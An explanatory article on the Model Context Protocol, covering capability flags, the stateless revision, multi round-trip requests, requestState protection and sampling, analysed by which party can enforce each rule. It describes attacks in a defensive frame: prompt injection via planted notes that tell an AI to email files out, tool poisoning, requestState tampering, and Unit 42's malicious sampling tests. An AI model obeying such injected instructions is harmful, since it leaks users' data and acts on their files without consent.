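# Capability negotiation between AI agents and tool servers, and what it can enforce

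## How agents connect to tools, and who has to be trusted

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to act on that text to read a file or send an email. An AI agent is roughly a model with such software around it, running in a loop. Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of model and data source. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025), a survey of MCP's security, calls this the M × N integration problem, because M model providers and N data sources need up to M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each party implements the protocol only once.

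David Soria Parra proposed the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the protocol as open source on 25 November of that year. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, give this history. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which sits under the Linux Foundation. The maintainers name each revision of the specification by its date:

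- **2024-11-05**: the first release.
- **2025-03-26**: remote servers and authorization.
- **2025-06-18**: elicitation (a server's request for the user's input) and structured output.
- **2025-11-25**: the last revision with an opening handshake between client and server.
- **2026-07-28**: the current revision, with no handshake. Sampling and roots, two features by which servers draw on the client's side, are now deprecated.

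Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), so old and new behaviour will coexist for some time.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds inflate such figures, so they are better evidence of growth than of the number of users. Two other figures measure use more directly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers in July 2026 and that millions of people used them each day. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level.

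### One request, there and back

Suppose someone asks a desktop chat program to summarize a file of meeting notes. The chat program is the **host**, the application that the user works in and that runs the model, often by calling a provider's computers over the internet. The **server** is a separate program that offers tools and data, in this case access to files. The **client** is a component inside the host that uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server, so a host with five servers has five clients. The request then goes as follows.

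1. The client sends the file server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with its tool definitions, each of which includes a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The host pools the definitions from all its servers.
2. The host sends the model the user's request, together with the tool definitions and the conversation so far.
3. The model produces a piece of structured text that names a tool, `read_file`, and a path. The model has no connection to the server, and nothing happens until the host acts on this text.
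4. The host works out which server offers the tool. It may show the user a permission prompt first. The client then sends the call.
5. The server opens the file with whatever access rights the operating system gives it, and returns the contents.
6. The host adds the contents to the conversation and runs the model again. The model writes the summary and the host displays it.

The call in step 4 is a JSON-RPC message. JSON-RPC is a convention by which one program calls a function in another by sending a small structured text; the reply carries the same `id`, so that the caller can match the two. Under the revision of July 2026 the call might look like this:

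```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "notes/tuesday.txt" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The message has no field for where the path came from, so the server receives the same request whether the user typed the path, the model guessed it, or the model picked it up from a document written by a stranger.

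Tools are functions the model can call. Servers can also offer resources, which are data such as a file's contents, and prompts, which are message templates the user can pick from. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's introductory guide, a database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that holds the database's schema, and a prompt with a few sample queries.

The host makes most of the decisions in this arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it responsible for deciding which connections to allow, enforcing consent and security policy, and merging material from different servers. The document also states a design principle that a server should neither read the whole conversation nor see into other servers. The host has to enforce this principle because only the host holds the whole conversation.

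### Local and remote servers

A transport is the channel that carries the messages, and MCP has two standard ones. With **stdio**, the client starts the server as a process on the user's own machine, and the two exchange lines of text through the standard input and output streams. With **Streamable HTTP**, the client sends each message as a web request to the server's address, and the server usually runs on someone else's computer and serves many clients at once. The messages mean the same thing on both. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), which covers the transports, allows only clients to send requests, so a server that needs something from the user has to ask for it in its reply to a call.

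The choice of transport matters a good deal for security. A remote server can't open files on the user's disk and has only the data that clients send it and whatever its operator already holds. A local server is an ordinary program that, unless confined, can do most of what the user's other programs can do. The Model Context Protocol project notes in its security policy that client and server may run with equivalent privileges over stdio, so it doesn't count attacks by one on the other as vulnerabilities in the protocol. Installing a local server therefore requires about as much trust in its developer as installing any other program.

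### What MUST can do

A specification depends on developers to write software that follows it. MCP's maintainers grade their rules with capitalised key words, which *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a rule that developers may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional.

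The only consequence a specification can itself impose for breaking a MUST is that the software doesn't conform, which won't deter an attacker. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) made this point as an April Fools' joke by proposing a standard under which attackers would set a particular bit in their internet packets to 1 and everyone else would leave it at 0.

A MUST is effective when it binds the party that would be harmed by a violation. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists one such rule, new in July 2026, for the login step in which an authorization server gives the client a code to exchange for access. If the response names its issuer, the client must check that name against the one it has on record before using the code. A dishonest authorization server can't switch the check off, because the client performs it. By contrast, a malicious server can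 break the rule that both parties must respect each other's declared capabilities, and an honest client can only refuse to cooperate.

Some of MCP's most important rules do not have the formal force of a MUST. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), in its overview for the November 2025 revision, says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the key words their special meaning only in capitals. The maintainers also acknowledge there that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and say that implementors SHOULD build consent into their applications. Going by that page, a host that runs every tool without asking violates only a recommendation.

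### Two meanings of "capability"

In MCP, a capability is a flag for an optional feature. A client that can pass a server's questions on to the user declares `elicitation`, as in the message above, and a server that offers tools declares `tools`. In the November 2025 revision, the flags establish "which optional protocol features will be available during the session", according to Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle*. Since July 2026, MCP has had no session, and the client attaches its flags to every request.

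In an older sense from computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource that includes the right to use it. The holder can usually pass it on. An open file descriptor on a Unix system is a close example. A process that receives one from another process can read the file, even if it had no permission to open that file by name.

MCP's capability flags don't grant permissions. A server gains no access to files by declaring `resources`, and a local server that declares no capabilities may still be able to read the user's entire home directory, because the operating system controls file access. Declared capabilities are easy to confuse with permissions. Gaire and colleagues describe governance in MCP as "enforced at the protocol edge via the capabilities handshake and runtime permissions". That seems right for runtime permissions, since a host can decline to forward a call,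 but the handshake only establishes which kinds of message each side should expect from the other.

### Prompt injection

Suppose a stranger has added a sentence to the meeting notes that tells any AI assistant reading them to email the whole folder to an outside address. If the host is also connected to an email server, the model's next output may be a call to that server's sending tool. This is **prompt injection**, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool output among the places such text can appear. They also describe attacks that turn read-only access into a write, as happens here. The file server only read a file, and every message was well formed.

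Models can't reliably screen out such text because they process all their input together. The host joins its own instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the contents of the file into one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. Developers put markers around the parts and train models to give a user's words more weight than a document's. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will always do so, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail.

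Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database parses the command without the data in it. A language model has no separate parser for commands. It reads the document and follows the instructions in the same computation. Users also often want a model to obey a file, such as when they ask it to set up a project the way the project's notes describe. Whether a sentence is an instruction or data then depends on what the user meant, and a marker around the file doesn't settle that.

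### Who might misbehave

Attacks on MCP differ mainly in who is dishonest, and three cases cover most of them.

- **A malicious server.** Someone wrote the server to do harm, or took it over later. It can return false results, keep whatever the client sends it, or place instructions to the model in its tool definitions, which is known as tool poisoning. Gaire and colleagues also describe "rug pulls", in which a developer changes a tool's definition after users have installed it. A malicious server that runs locally may not need the model at all, since it can go straight to the user's files.
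- **An honest server that returns hostile content.** The server does exactly what its definition promises, but an outsider wrote the file, web page or email that it fetches. The meeting notes are an example. Vetting the server's code does nothing against this.
- **A malicious client.** Here the server is at risk, along with the people whose data it guards. A remote server often has only the client's word that a user approved a particular call. In its security guidance, Model Context Protocol (2025) describes malicious clients that obtain authorization codes without the user's proper consent, by way of a server that connects to another company's service. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker borrows the authority of a legitimate program.

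Advice on MCP security tends to mix measures that the protocol could require with measures that only a particular program can take. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers both guidance for current deployments and areas where the protocol itself may need to change. It helps to separate the two by asking, for each safety property, which party can enforce it even when another party misbehaves.

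The host can enforce the principle that a server shouldn't see the whole conversation, even against a malicious server, because the host decides what to send. However, the model may copy parts of the conversation into the arguments of a tool call, and the server will receive them unless the host inspects the arguments too. The host's instructions do little to restrict a malicious local server to one folder, so the operating system or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running a program) has to confine it. If the user wants a remote server to delete the notes after processing them, nobody on the user's side can enforce this.

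## How capabilities are declared and used during a call

Many MCP features are optional. A command-line client may be unable to show a form, and a small weather server may offer only tools, so each party has to learn what the other can handle. Up to revision 2025-11-25, client and server exchanged this information once, in a handshake at the start of the connection. Under revision 2026-07-28, the client attaches the information to every request. The handshake is still in use because the official TypeScript library performs it unless a developer opts in to the newer revision, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

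### The handshake in revision 2025-11-25

A connection under this revision opens with three messages.

1. The client sends an `initialize` request. It names the protocol version the client would like to use, normally the newest it supports, and lists the client's capabilities and the name and version of its software.
2. The server replies with its own capabilities and identity. If it supports the requested version, it must answer with that version. Otherwise it names another, and the client should disconnect if it can't use that one. The reply may also include instructions for using the server, written in ordinary language for the model.
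3. The client sends an `initialized` notification, which needs no answer. Before this arrives, the server should send nothing except pings and log messages.

The first two messages might look like this for the notes server of the previous section:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 0,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "clientInfo": { "name": "notes-chat", "version": "3.1" },
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
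    "capabilities": { "elicitation": { "form": {} }, "roots": {} }
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 0,
  "result": {
    "serverInfo": { "name": "notes-files", "version": "1.4" },
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": { "tools": { "listChanged": true }, "resources": {} },
    "instructions": "File names are dates. Search before reading."
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol lifecycle page requires both parties, from then on, to use only the capabilities they have negotiated. "Negotiated" is used loosely here, because the parties choose between options only for the protocol version. Each party publishes its own list of capabilities, and the other cannot change it.

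The client's flags limit what the server may ask for, and the server's flags show the client which methods are worth calling. In the example, the server may ask the user to fill in a form, but it may not ask for a completion (text that the client's model generates). The client may call tools and read resources, but it has no reason to ask for prompt templates.

| Flag | Party | Meaning | Change in July 2026 |
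|---|---|---|---|
| `roots` | Client | Can tell the server which directories or files to work in | Deprecated |
| `sampling` | Client | Can run a server's prompt on the client's model; the sub-flag `tools` lets that prompt include tools | Deprecated |
| `elicitation` | Client | Can put a server's question to the user, through a form (`form`) or a web page (`url`) | None |
| `tools` | Server | Offers functions to call; `listChanged` means it announces changes to the list | None |
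| `resources` | Server | Offers data to read; `subscribe` means it announces changes to single items | New subscription method |
| `prompts` | Server | Offers message templates | None |
| `logging` | Server | Sends structured log messages | Deprecated |
| `completions` | Server | Suggests values for arguments as the user types | None |
| `tasks` | Both | Supports long-running operations | Now an extension |
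| `experimental` | Both | Supports non-standard features | None |
| `extensions` | Both | Supports named additions to the core protocol | New |

A missing flag means that the party doesn't support the feature. An empty `elicitation` object counts as support for forms only, an unusual rule that Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) keeps for compatibility with older software.

### Capabilities in every request

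The maintainers removed the handshake mainly to make remote servers easier to run. An operator typically runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which passes each request to whichever copy is free. With a handshake, only the copy that handled it has a record of what the client declared, so the operator has to keep sending that client to the same copy or give all the copies shared storage. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the proposal that removed the handshake, adds that the client has to start over if its copy of the server fails. Hefner and Roth rejected an optional handshake because every client and server would then need two code paths.

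Since July 2026, each request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` field. The server must reject a request that lacks either. An empty capabilities object means the client supports no optional features, and the server must not rely on capabilities declared in an earlier request, even on the same connection.

Under the handshake, one declaration held for the whole connection. Declaring capabilities with each request gives the client finer control. The Model Context Protocol overview describes this declaration as listing the capabilities "relevant to this request", so a host could declare elicitation for a call the user has just started and leave it out of a call that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

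Hefner and Roth note that servers must now authenticate and authorize every request, since there is no opening phase to rely on. Clients should send their name and version, but the protocol doesn't verify them, and the overview advises against basing security decisions on them.

A client that wants to know a server's capabilities in advance can send a `server/discover` request. Every server has to support this method, but clients may skip it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply lists the server's supported versions and capabilities, and may include its name and its instructions for the model. A client that skips discovery simply makes its call and deals with the error if something doesn't match:

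- **-32021, missing capability.** The call needs a client feature that the request didn't declare. The error lists the missing capabilities.
- **-32022, unsupported version.** The server lists the versions it supports, and the client should pick one and try again.
- **-32601, method not found.** The client has called a method that the server doesn't offer.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client that supports only the handshake fails against a server that supports only the new revision, and a client that supports only the new revision fails against a server that supports only the handshake. A client that supports both revisions sends a new-style request first and falls back to the handshake if the answer doesn't look like one from a new server. The server's answer therefore determines which revision's rules apply to the connection. A developer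 who wants only the newer rules can pin the version in the TypeScript library, which then won't connect to older servers.

### Tool lists that don't depend on the connection

Under the older revision, a server could change its tool list partway through a session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server whose `query` tool appears only after the model has called `connect_database`. The new revision forbids lists from varying between connections or as a side effect of other requests. The server therefore has to list `query` from the start and have it take a `connection_id`, which `connect_database` returns.

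Alexander's reasons are mostly practical. Hosts used sessions differently. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one for as long as the program ran. A server that stored a shopping cart in the session might therefore lose it before the next call, or share it between unrelated conversations. Hosts also couldn't safely reuse a tool list from one session in another, so a host with many subagents (helper agents that each handle part of a job) had to fetch every server's list again for each subagent.

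The rule's security benefit seems modest. Someone who inspects an honest server's tools sees the same list as any other user with the same access rights. But the list may change over time, so the rule doesn't show that today's tools are the ones a user approved last week. A malicious server can also ignore the rule.

Alexander calls values like `connection_id` handles. They are ordinary strings that the model copies from one call to the next, so they end up in chat logs and subagents' prompts. If the server has authenticated users, it should check on every call that the user is allowed to use the handle. If it has none, anyone who obtains the handle can use it, and Alexander recommends making it from at least 128 random bits and limiting its lifetime. A handle that anyone can use once they have it is a capability in the older sense from computer security, unlike the flags in the table.

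### Server requests have to belong to a client's call

Some calls can't finish without something from the client's side, such as an answer from the user, a completion from the model or a list of roots. Under revision 2025-11-25, the server obtained these by sending a request to the client, usually while handling a call. The rules for web connections also allowed a server to send requests on a separate stream, unrelated to any request from the client, so a server's dialog could in principle appear while the user was doing something else.

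Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (SEP-2260, 2026) now allows sampling, elicitation and roots requests only as part of a call that the client has made. (A SEP is a formal proposal to change the specification.) The stated reasons are that the client can judge a request better when it knows what the server will use the information for, and that users will see that a question results from something they did. The rule also simplifies transports, which no longer need to carry unprompted requests from the server.

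The ban disrupted very little. The group searched GitHub for projects that sent unprompted requests and found one, which belonged to the proposal's author and used a contrived scenario. The group also considered a capability flag, such as `sampling.standalone`, for clients that accept these requests, but rejected the idea because it knew of nobody who wanted the feature.

A rule of this kind would normally restrain only honest servers, but the maintainers also removed the channel that servers used to send requests. Under the new revision, a server can ask for input only in its reply to a call, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes the older pattern as no longer supported. Clients can enforce this themselves. For example, the Model Context Protocol TypeScript library drops any request from the server on a connection that uses the new revision.

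The client learns which call led to the question, but not whether the question has anything to do with that call. A weather server can still respond to a request for a forecast by asking for the user's date of birth, and the client or the user has to notice that this is odd.

### Multi round-trip requests

In the new pattern, a server that needs more information ends the call early and tells the client what is missing. The client gathers the answers and repeats the whole call with the answers attached. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), which proposes the pattern, gives an example in which an agent calls a bug tracker's `update_work_item` tool to mark bug 4522 as resolved. The tracker requires resolved bugs to have certain fields.

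1. The client sends the call.
2. The server needs to know how the bug was resolved. It returns a result of type `input_required`, with a form for the user in the field `inputRequests`. This ends the first request.
3. The user picks "Duplicate". The client repeats the call with the same arguments, a new request ID and the user's answer.
4. A duplicate needs a link to the original bug, so the server returns `input_required` again. This time it adds a `requestState`, a string that contains the first answer.
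5. The user enters 4301. The client makes the call a third time, with the new answer and an exact copy of the `requestState`.
6. The server now has everything it needs. It updates the bug and returns a result of type `complete`.

Leaving out the metadata, the third call has these parameters:

```json
{
  "requestState": "(string from the server, returned unchanged)",
  "inputResponses": {
    "duplicate_of": {
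      "content": { "duplicateOfId": 4301 },
      "action": "accept"
    }
  },
  "name": "update_work_item",
  "arguments": {
    "fields": { "System.State": "Resolved" },
    "workItemId": 4522
  }
}
```

The server didn't have to store anything between the three calls, so a different copy could have handled each one. Under the old pattern, the copy that sent the question had to keep the call open, and the load balancer might well have routed the user's answer to another copy.

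Servers may reply in this way only when the client calls a tool, reads a resource or fetches a prompt. The client can also abandon the call at any point. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* notes that if the user declines a request for a completion, the client doesn't have to repeat the call, because no server is waiting for it. The protocol sets no limit on the number of rounds, so a faulty or malicious server could keep sending requests forever. The official Python and TypeScript clients stop after ten rounds unless a developer changes the setting.

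### Protecting requestState

With `requestState`, the server gives the client a string that records the state of an unfinished operation, and the client later returns it. The rules forbid the client to read or change the string, but the server can't enforce this. The Model Context Protocol page on the pattern therefore requires servers to treat the returned string as attacker-controlled input. If the string affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect its integrity and reject any string that fails the check. In practice, the server attaches a code computed from the string with a secret key, so a client without the key can't produce a valid code for an altered string.

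*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes an attack that is possible when a server only encodes the `requestState` string, without a key. In the example, a tool asks the user to confirm before it deletes three files, and stores its current step and the list of files in `requestState`. A malicious client can change the step so that the confirmation appears to be complete, and put a different file on the list. The server then deletes a file that no user agreed to delete.

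An integrity check doesn't stop a client from sending a genuine string again later or passing it to someone else. Servers should therefore record in the string which user and call it belongs to, and when it expires. A client can still reuse the string before it expires, so if an action must happen only once, such as redeeming a voucher, the server has to keep its own record of the strings it has accepted.

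Which of these protections a developer gets by default depends on the library. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the Python library, the library's standard server encrypts the string by default, ties it to the original call and makes it expire after ten minutes. It also ties the string to the user, but only if the library itself checked the user's login. Many operators have a separate proxy check logins, in which case the string isn't tied to the user unless the developer supplies the user's identity another way. The library's low-level server sends the string exactly as the developer wrote it. The TypeScript library has a helper that the developer has to set up. It signs the string but doesn't encrypt it, so the client can still read the contents.

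These requirements bind the server, which is also the party harmed if someone tampers with the string, so a carefully implemented server can rely on them whatever the client does. But they cover only the server's own data. The user's answers travel separately, in `inputResponses`, and the server has no way to verify that a person gave them. The sample client in the Python guide accepts every form and fills in the same cloud region each time, without asking anyone. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but the server receives the same message as it would if a user had chosen that region.

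### Calls that act twice

Because the client repeats the whole call, a tool can do the same thing twice. In the older style, a tool's code could do some work, pause while the user answered a question, and carry on from the same line. In the new style, the code returns when it needs an answer and runs again from the top when the client calls again. Suppose a booking tool reserves a hotel room and then asks whether the guest wants breakfast. If a developer converts it to the new style carelessly, the second call reserves a second room.

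The simplest fix is for the tool to ask every question before it does anything that matters. Where that isn't possible, it can record in `requestState` that it has already made the reservation. Körbächer considers this restructuring the hardest part of moving to the new revision, and harder than the new field names suggest.

A lost connection can have the same effect. Under the older revision, a client could reconnect and pick up a reply it had missed. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removes this option, according to its list of changes, and a client whose connection breaks must send the request again under a new ID. Under Hefner and Roth's proposal, the server treats the broken connection as a cancellation and stops work as soon as practical, but it may already have reserved the room. The server also can't use the ID to recognise the second request as a repeat.

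For destructive operations, Körbächer recommends putting a unique identifier in the `requestState` and having the server record which identifiers it has used. This protects an operation that the client resumes, but a call that never reached the `input_required` stage has no `requestState`, so the tool would need a separate identifier, perhaps passed as an argument. Either way, the server needs storage that all its copies can access. The redesign was meant to remove that need, and it does so for most tools.

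### A client that offers only forms

Suppose the notes server has a tool called `digest_notes`, which collects a week's notes and relies on the client's model to summarize them. The client supports forms but not sampling, and declares this in its call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "digest_notes",
    "arguments": { "week": 31 },
    "_meta": {
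      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

An honest server sees that `sampling` is missing. If the tool can't work without it, the server must return an error that names the missing capability:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "error": {
    "code": -32021,
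    "message": "This tool needs the client's model",
    "data": { "requiredCapabilities": { "sampling": {} } }
  }
}
```

It could also work without the client's model, for example by returning the notes unchanged or using a model that the server's operator pays for. The developer may not have to write code to check whether the client has declared sampling. If a tool built with the TypeScript library requests a completion from a client that hasn't, the library blocks the request and returns this error itself.

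A dishonest author can leave the check out of the server's code. The server can then return a well-formed `input_required` result that contains a sampling request. This breaks the rule about declared capabilities, and the client has to refuse the request.

A client with no code for sampling can't comply with a request for it. The Python guide describes the equivalent case for elicitation, where a default function returns an error and the call fails if the developer hasn't registered a function to handle such requests. The outcome is less certain when a host supports sampling but has left the flag out for this server. Both libraries pass each incoming request to the function registered for its type, and the specification's requirements for clients in this pattern don't include checking requests against the capabilities they declared. A host that allows sampling for only some servers should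 make that check itself, or give the servers it distrusts a client with no sampling function. The Python library also lets a developer take over the loop and reject certain types of request.

If its sampling request is refused, the server can still put the same text into an ordinary tool result, which the host will normally add to the conversation for the model to process. The refusal does prevent the server from getting a separate model run on a prompt it wrote, with the output sent straight back to it.

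### What each party's declaration can withhold

A client that leaves out a flag and acts accordingly does withhold the feature, because only the client side can run the client's model, show the user a form or send the list of roots. A server that requests these anyway gets nothing. Declaring a flag commits the client to little, because the user or the host can still refuse any particular request.

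A server's declaration works differently from a client's, because a server can do most of what a user might fear without the client's help. Suppose a local server declares `tools` and lists a single tool that reads files. The client can't call a delete function that the server doesn't offer, but the server's own code can still delete files without any message in the protocol. Similarly, a server that doesn't declare `listChanged` indicates only that it won't announce changes to its tool list, not that the list will stay fixed.

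Neither the client nor the server can verify what the other claims to support without cryptographic proof of which program is running at the other end. A client that includes `elicitation` in a request declares that it accepts forms, but the server can't confirm that a person will read them. A server's capabilities list shows which methods a client can try. A false claim in that list is mostly harmless to the client, since it leads to an error or a useless reply. The list becomes a problem when a host or a reviewer treats it as an inventory of what the server can do.

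## Sampling, or server requests to use the client's model

The notes server's `digest_notes` tool relies on **sampling** to summarize a week's notes. The server writes a prompt, the host runs the prompt on a model it has access to, and the client returns the completion.

Sampling appeals to server developers mainly because they don't need an account with a model provider. When Microsoft's code editor added the feature, VS Code (2025) called it perhaps the most upvoted MCP capability. Servers could use the subscription a user already had, so their developers no longer had to manage API keys, the secret strings a provider uses to identify and bill customers. Sampling has been part of MCP since the first release. It is now deprecated but still works, and the server places the request inside its `input_required` reply.

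### What a server may ask for

The notes server might send this request:

```json
{
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "maxTokens": 400,
    "systemPrompt": "You write short digests of meeting notes.",
    "messages": [
      {
        "role": "user",
        "content": { "type": "text", "text": "Summarize: (notes for week 31)" }
      }
    ],
    "modelPreferences": { "costPriority": 0.8, "intelligencePriority": 0.3 },
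    "includeContext": "none"
  }
}
```

The server writes the entire prompt, including the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that models usually give extra weight. The client doesn't have to use all of it. The Model Context Protocol page on sampling gives the client a different amount of freedom for each part:

| Part of the request | What the server asks for | What the client may do |
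|---|---|---|
| `messages` | A completion for this text, image or audio | Let the user edit or refuse it |
| `systemPrompt` | Particular standing instructions | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
| `modelPreferences` | Weights for cost, speed and intelligence, and names of preferred models | Choose any model, though it should respect the named preferences |
| `maxTokens` | A maximum length for the completion | Nothing; it must respect the maximum |
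| `temperature`, `stopSequences`, `metadata` | Settings for randomness, stopping points and provider-specific options | Change or ignore them |
| `includeContext` | Extra material from this server or from all connected servers | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
| `tools`, `toolChoice` | Functions for the model to call, and whether it has to call one | Reject them unless it has declared support |

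A server can't require a specific model because the client may use a different provider. In the specification's example, a client without access to Claude maps a request for Claude Sonnet to a comparable Gemini model. The client's reply names the model it used, but the server can't verify this.

The token limit, `maxTokens`, is the only one of these settings that the client must follow. The server sets it, and a malicious server can set it very high, so it doesn't reliably protect the user, who pays for the tokens. A host that wants to control spending needs its own cap, which can be lower than `maxTokens` because a client that stops the model earlier still complies. The specification recommends that clients limit the rate of sampling requests, but doesn't require it.

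### Tools and context

A client that declares `sampling` with no sub-flags accepts only simple requests, in which the model reads a prompt and writes an answer. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025) proposed two sub-capabilities that cover all other requests.

With `sampling.tools`, the server can attach tool definitions to its prompt. In the specification's example, the server wants to know about the weather in Paris and London:

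1. The server sends the question with a definition of a `get_weather` tool.
2. The host's model responds with two calls to the tool, one for each city.
3. The client passes the calls to the server, and the server runs them.
4. The server sends a second sampling request, which contains the earlier messages and the two results.
5. The model writes the final answer, and the client returns it.

The server is effectively running its own agent on the client's tokens. The tools exist only within the sampling request and don't have to match any in the server's public list, so someone who has inspected that list may never have seen them.

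In this design the server runs the tools, so it can't use sampling to call tools on the user's other servers. Chafik considered letting the client offer those tools during sampling, with the user choosing which ones. He warned that a user who approved a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private email. But he noted that a client could add this feature without changing the protocol, so the separation depends on how each client is built.

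The other sub-capability, `sampling.context`, covers requests for extra context. A server can set `includeContext` to `thisServer` or `allServers`, and the client then adds material from those servers to the prompt. The completion goes back to the requesting server and may include some of that material. A weather server that asked for `allServers` might receive part of an email, despite the principle that servers shouldn't see into one another. The specification lets the client withhold sensitive material for this reason.

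Chafik says context inclusion is ambiguously defined and suggests that this may have discouraged developers from supporting sampling at all. The maintainers deprecated both values in November 2025 and will remove them no later than sampling itself.

The rules for the two sub-capabilities differ in strength. A server MUST NOT send tools to a client that hasn't declared `sampling.tools`, and Chafik's proposal requires an error if it does. A server SHOULD NOT request context from a client that hasn't declared support for it, but Chafik crossed out a matching requirement for an error. The weaker rule makes little difference to security, since the client can ignore a request for context whatever it has declared.

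### Who reviews the request

According to the Model Context Protocol page, a person SHOULD always be able to deny a sampling request. Applications SHOULD also let users view and edit the prompt before the model receives it, and review the completion before the server receives it. If a client follows the specification's diagram for the weather example, the user gives approval four times: for the first request, the tool calls, the second request and the final answer.

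None of this is a MUST, and the protocol doesn't prescribe an interface, so a client can conform without showing its sampling requests to anyone. The page does require both parties to "handle sensitive data appropriately", but that is too vague to test.

The specification recommends review of each sampling request, but in practice a host may ask for approval less often. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* describes approval for each server. Sampling works only while the agent is handling a request from the user, and Autopilot, a more autonomous mode, requires approval in advance. VS Code's older way of running agents, which it will remove in February 2027, also lets users restrict the models available to a server and read a log of its sampling requests, but the newer way doesn't.

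Approval per server spares users a series of dialogs that they might stop reading. But users are then accepting prompts that the server hasn't written yet, and a server that behaves well when they approve it can change later.

### Unit 42's demonstrations

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied what a malicious server can do with sampling. Its threat model assumes that the host, client and model work correctly, and that the server is either malicious from the start or compromised after installation. The study does not cover ordinary software bugs or how an attacker persuades someone to install the server.

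The researchers tested one coding assistant, which they don't name because other assistants that support sampling could have the same weaknesses. They built their server from a demonstration server by Anthropic and added a tool that summarizes code through sampling. In each test, the user asked for a summary of a source file, and the server added hidden instructions to the prompt it sent to the model.

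- **Hidden token use.** The instructions asked for a fictional story as well as the summary. The model wrote both, but the user saw only the summary. The story used tokens equivalent to about 1,000 words, charged to the user.
- **Instructions that persist.** The model included new instructions in its response, which then became part of the conversation. When the user asked a follow-up question, the assistant answered in pirate speak.
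- **An unnoticed file write.** The instructions led the assistant to call a file-writing tool, which saved the response on the user's machine. The assistant did mention this, but in the middle of the summary, where a user could easily miss it. The malicious server itself supplied the tool, though Unit 42 notes that an ordinary file server could have done so.

The first result depended on this assistant condensing tool output before displaying it. The story therefore appeared only in the server's raw output, which few users would open. Unit 42 acknowledges that other hosts may show the full response or warn about hidden content. The file write depended less on the display, because evidence of it was visible on the screen. Unit 42 says the write happened without the user's explicit consent. A host that asked before each tool call would have given the user a chance to stop it.

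The study doesn't report success rates or how many attempts the researchers made. It shows that the attacks can work against one product, but not how often they work or how other models would respond.

Only the first of the three attacks needs sampling, because it aims to use up the user's tokens on a prompt from the server. In the other two, an ordinary tool result could have carried the same instructions.

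Unit 42 tested an assistant that used the older handshake, but the July 2026 delivery rules would probably not have helped, because the user had asked for a summary in every case and so each sampling request belonged to a genuine call. The recommended review might have helped more, since someone who read the whole prompt could have seen the added instructions. However, these came at the end, where a reader might miss them.

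Unit 42 recommends several defences, including limits on tokens and request frequency, fixed templates that separate the user's content from the server's additions, and scans for suspicious phrases, but its article reports no tests of them. A client can enforce the numerical limits against any server because it only has to count tokens and requests. Scanning is less dependable because an attacker can reword the instructions.

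### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

The formal proposal is SEP-2577, by Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*. It gives three reasons for deprecating sampling.

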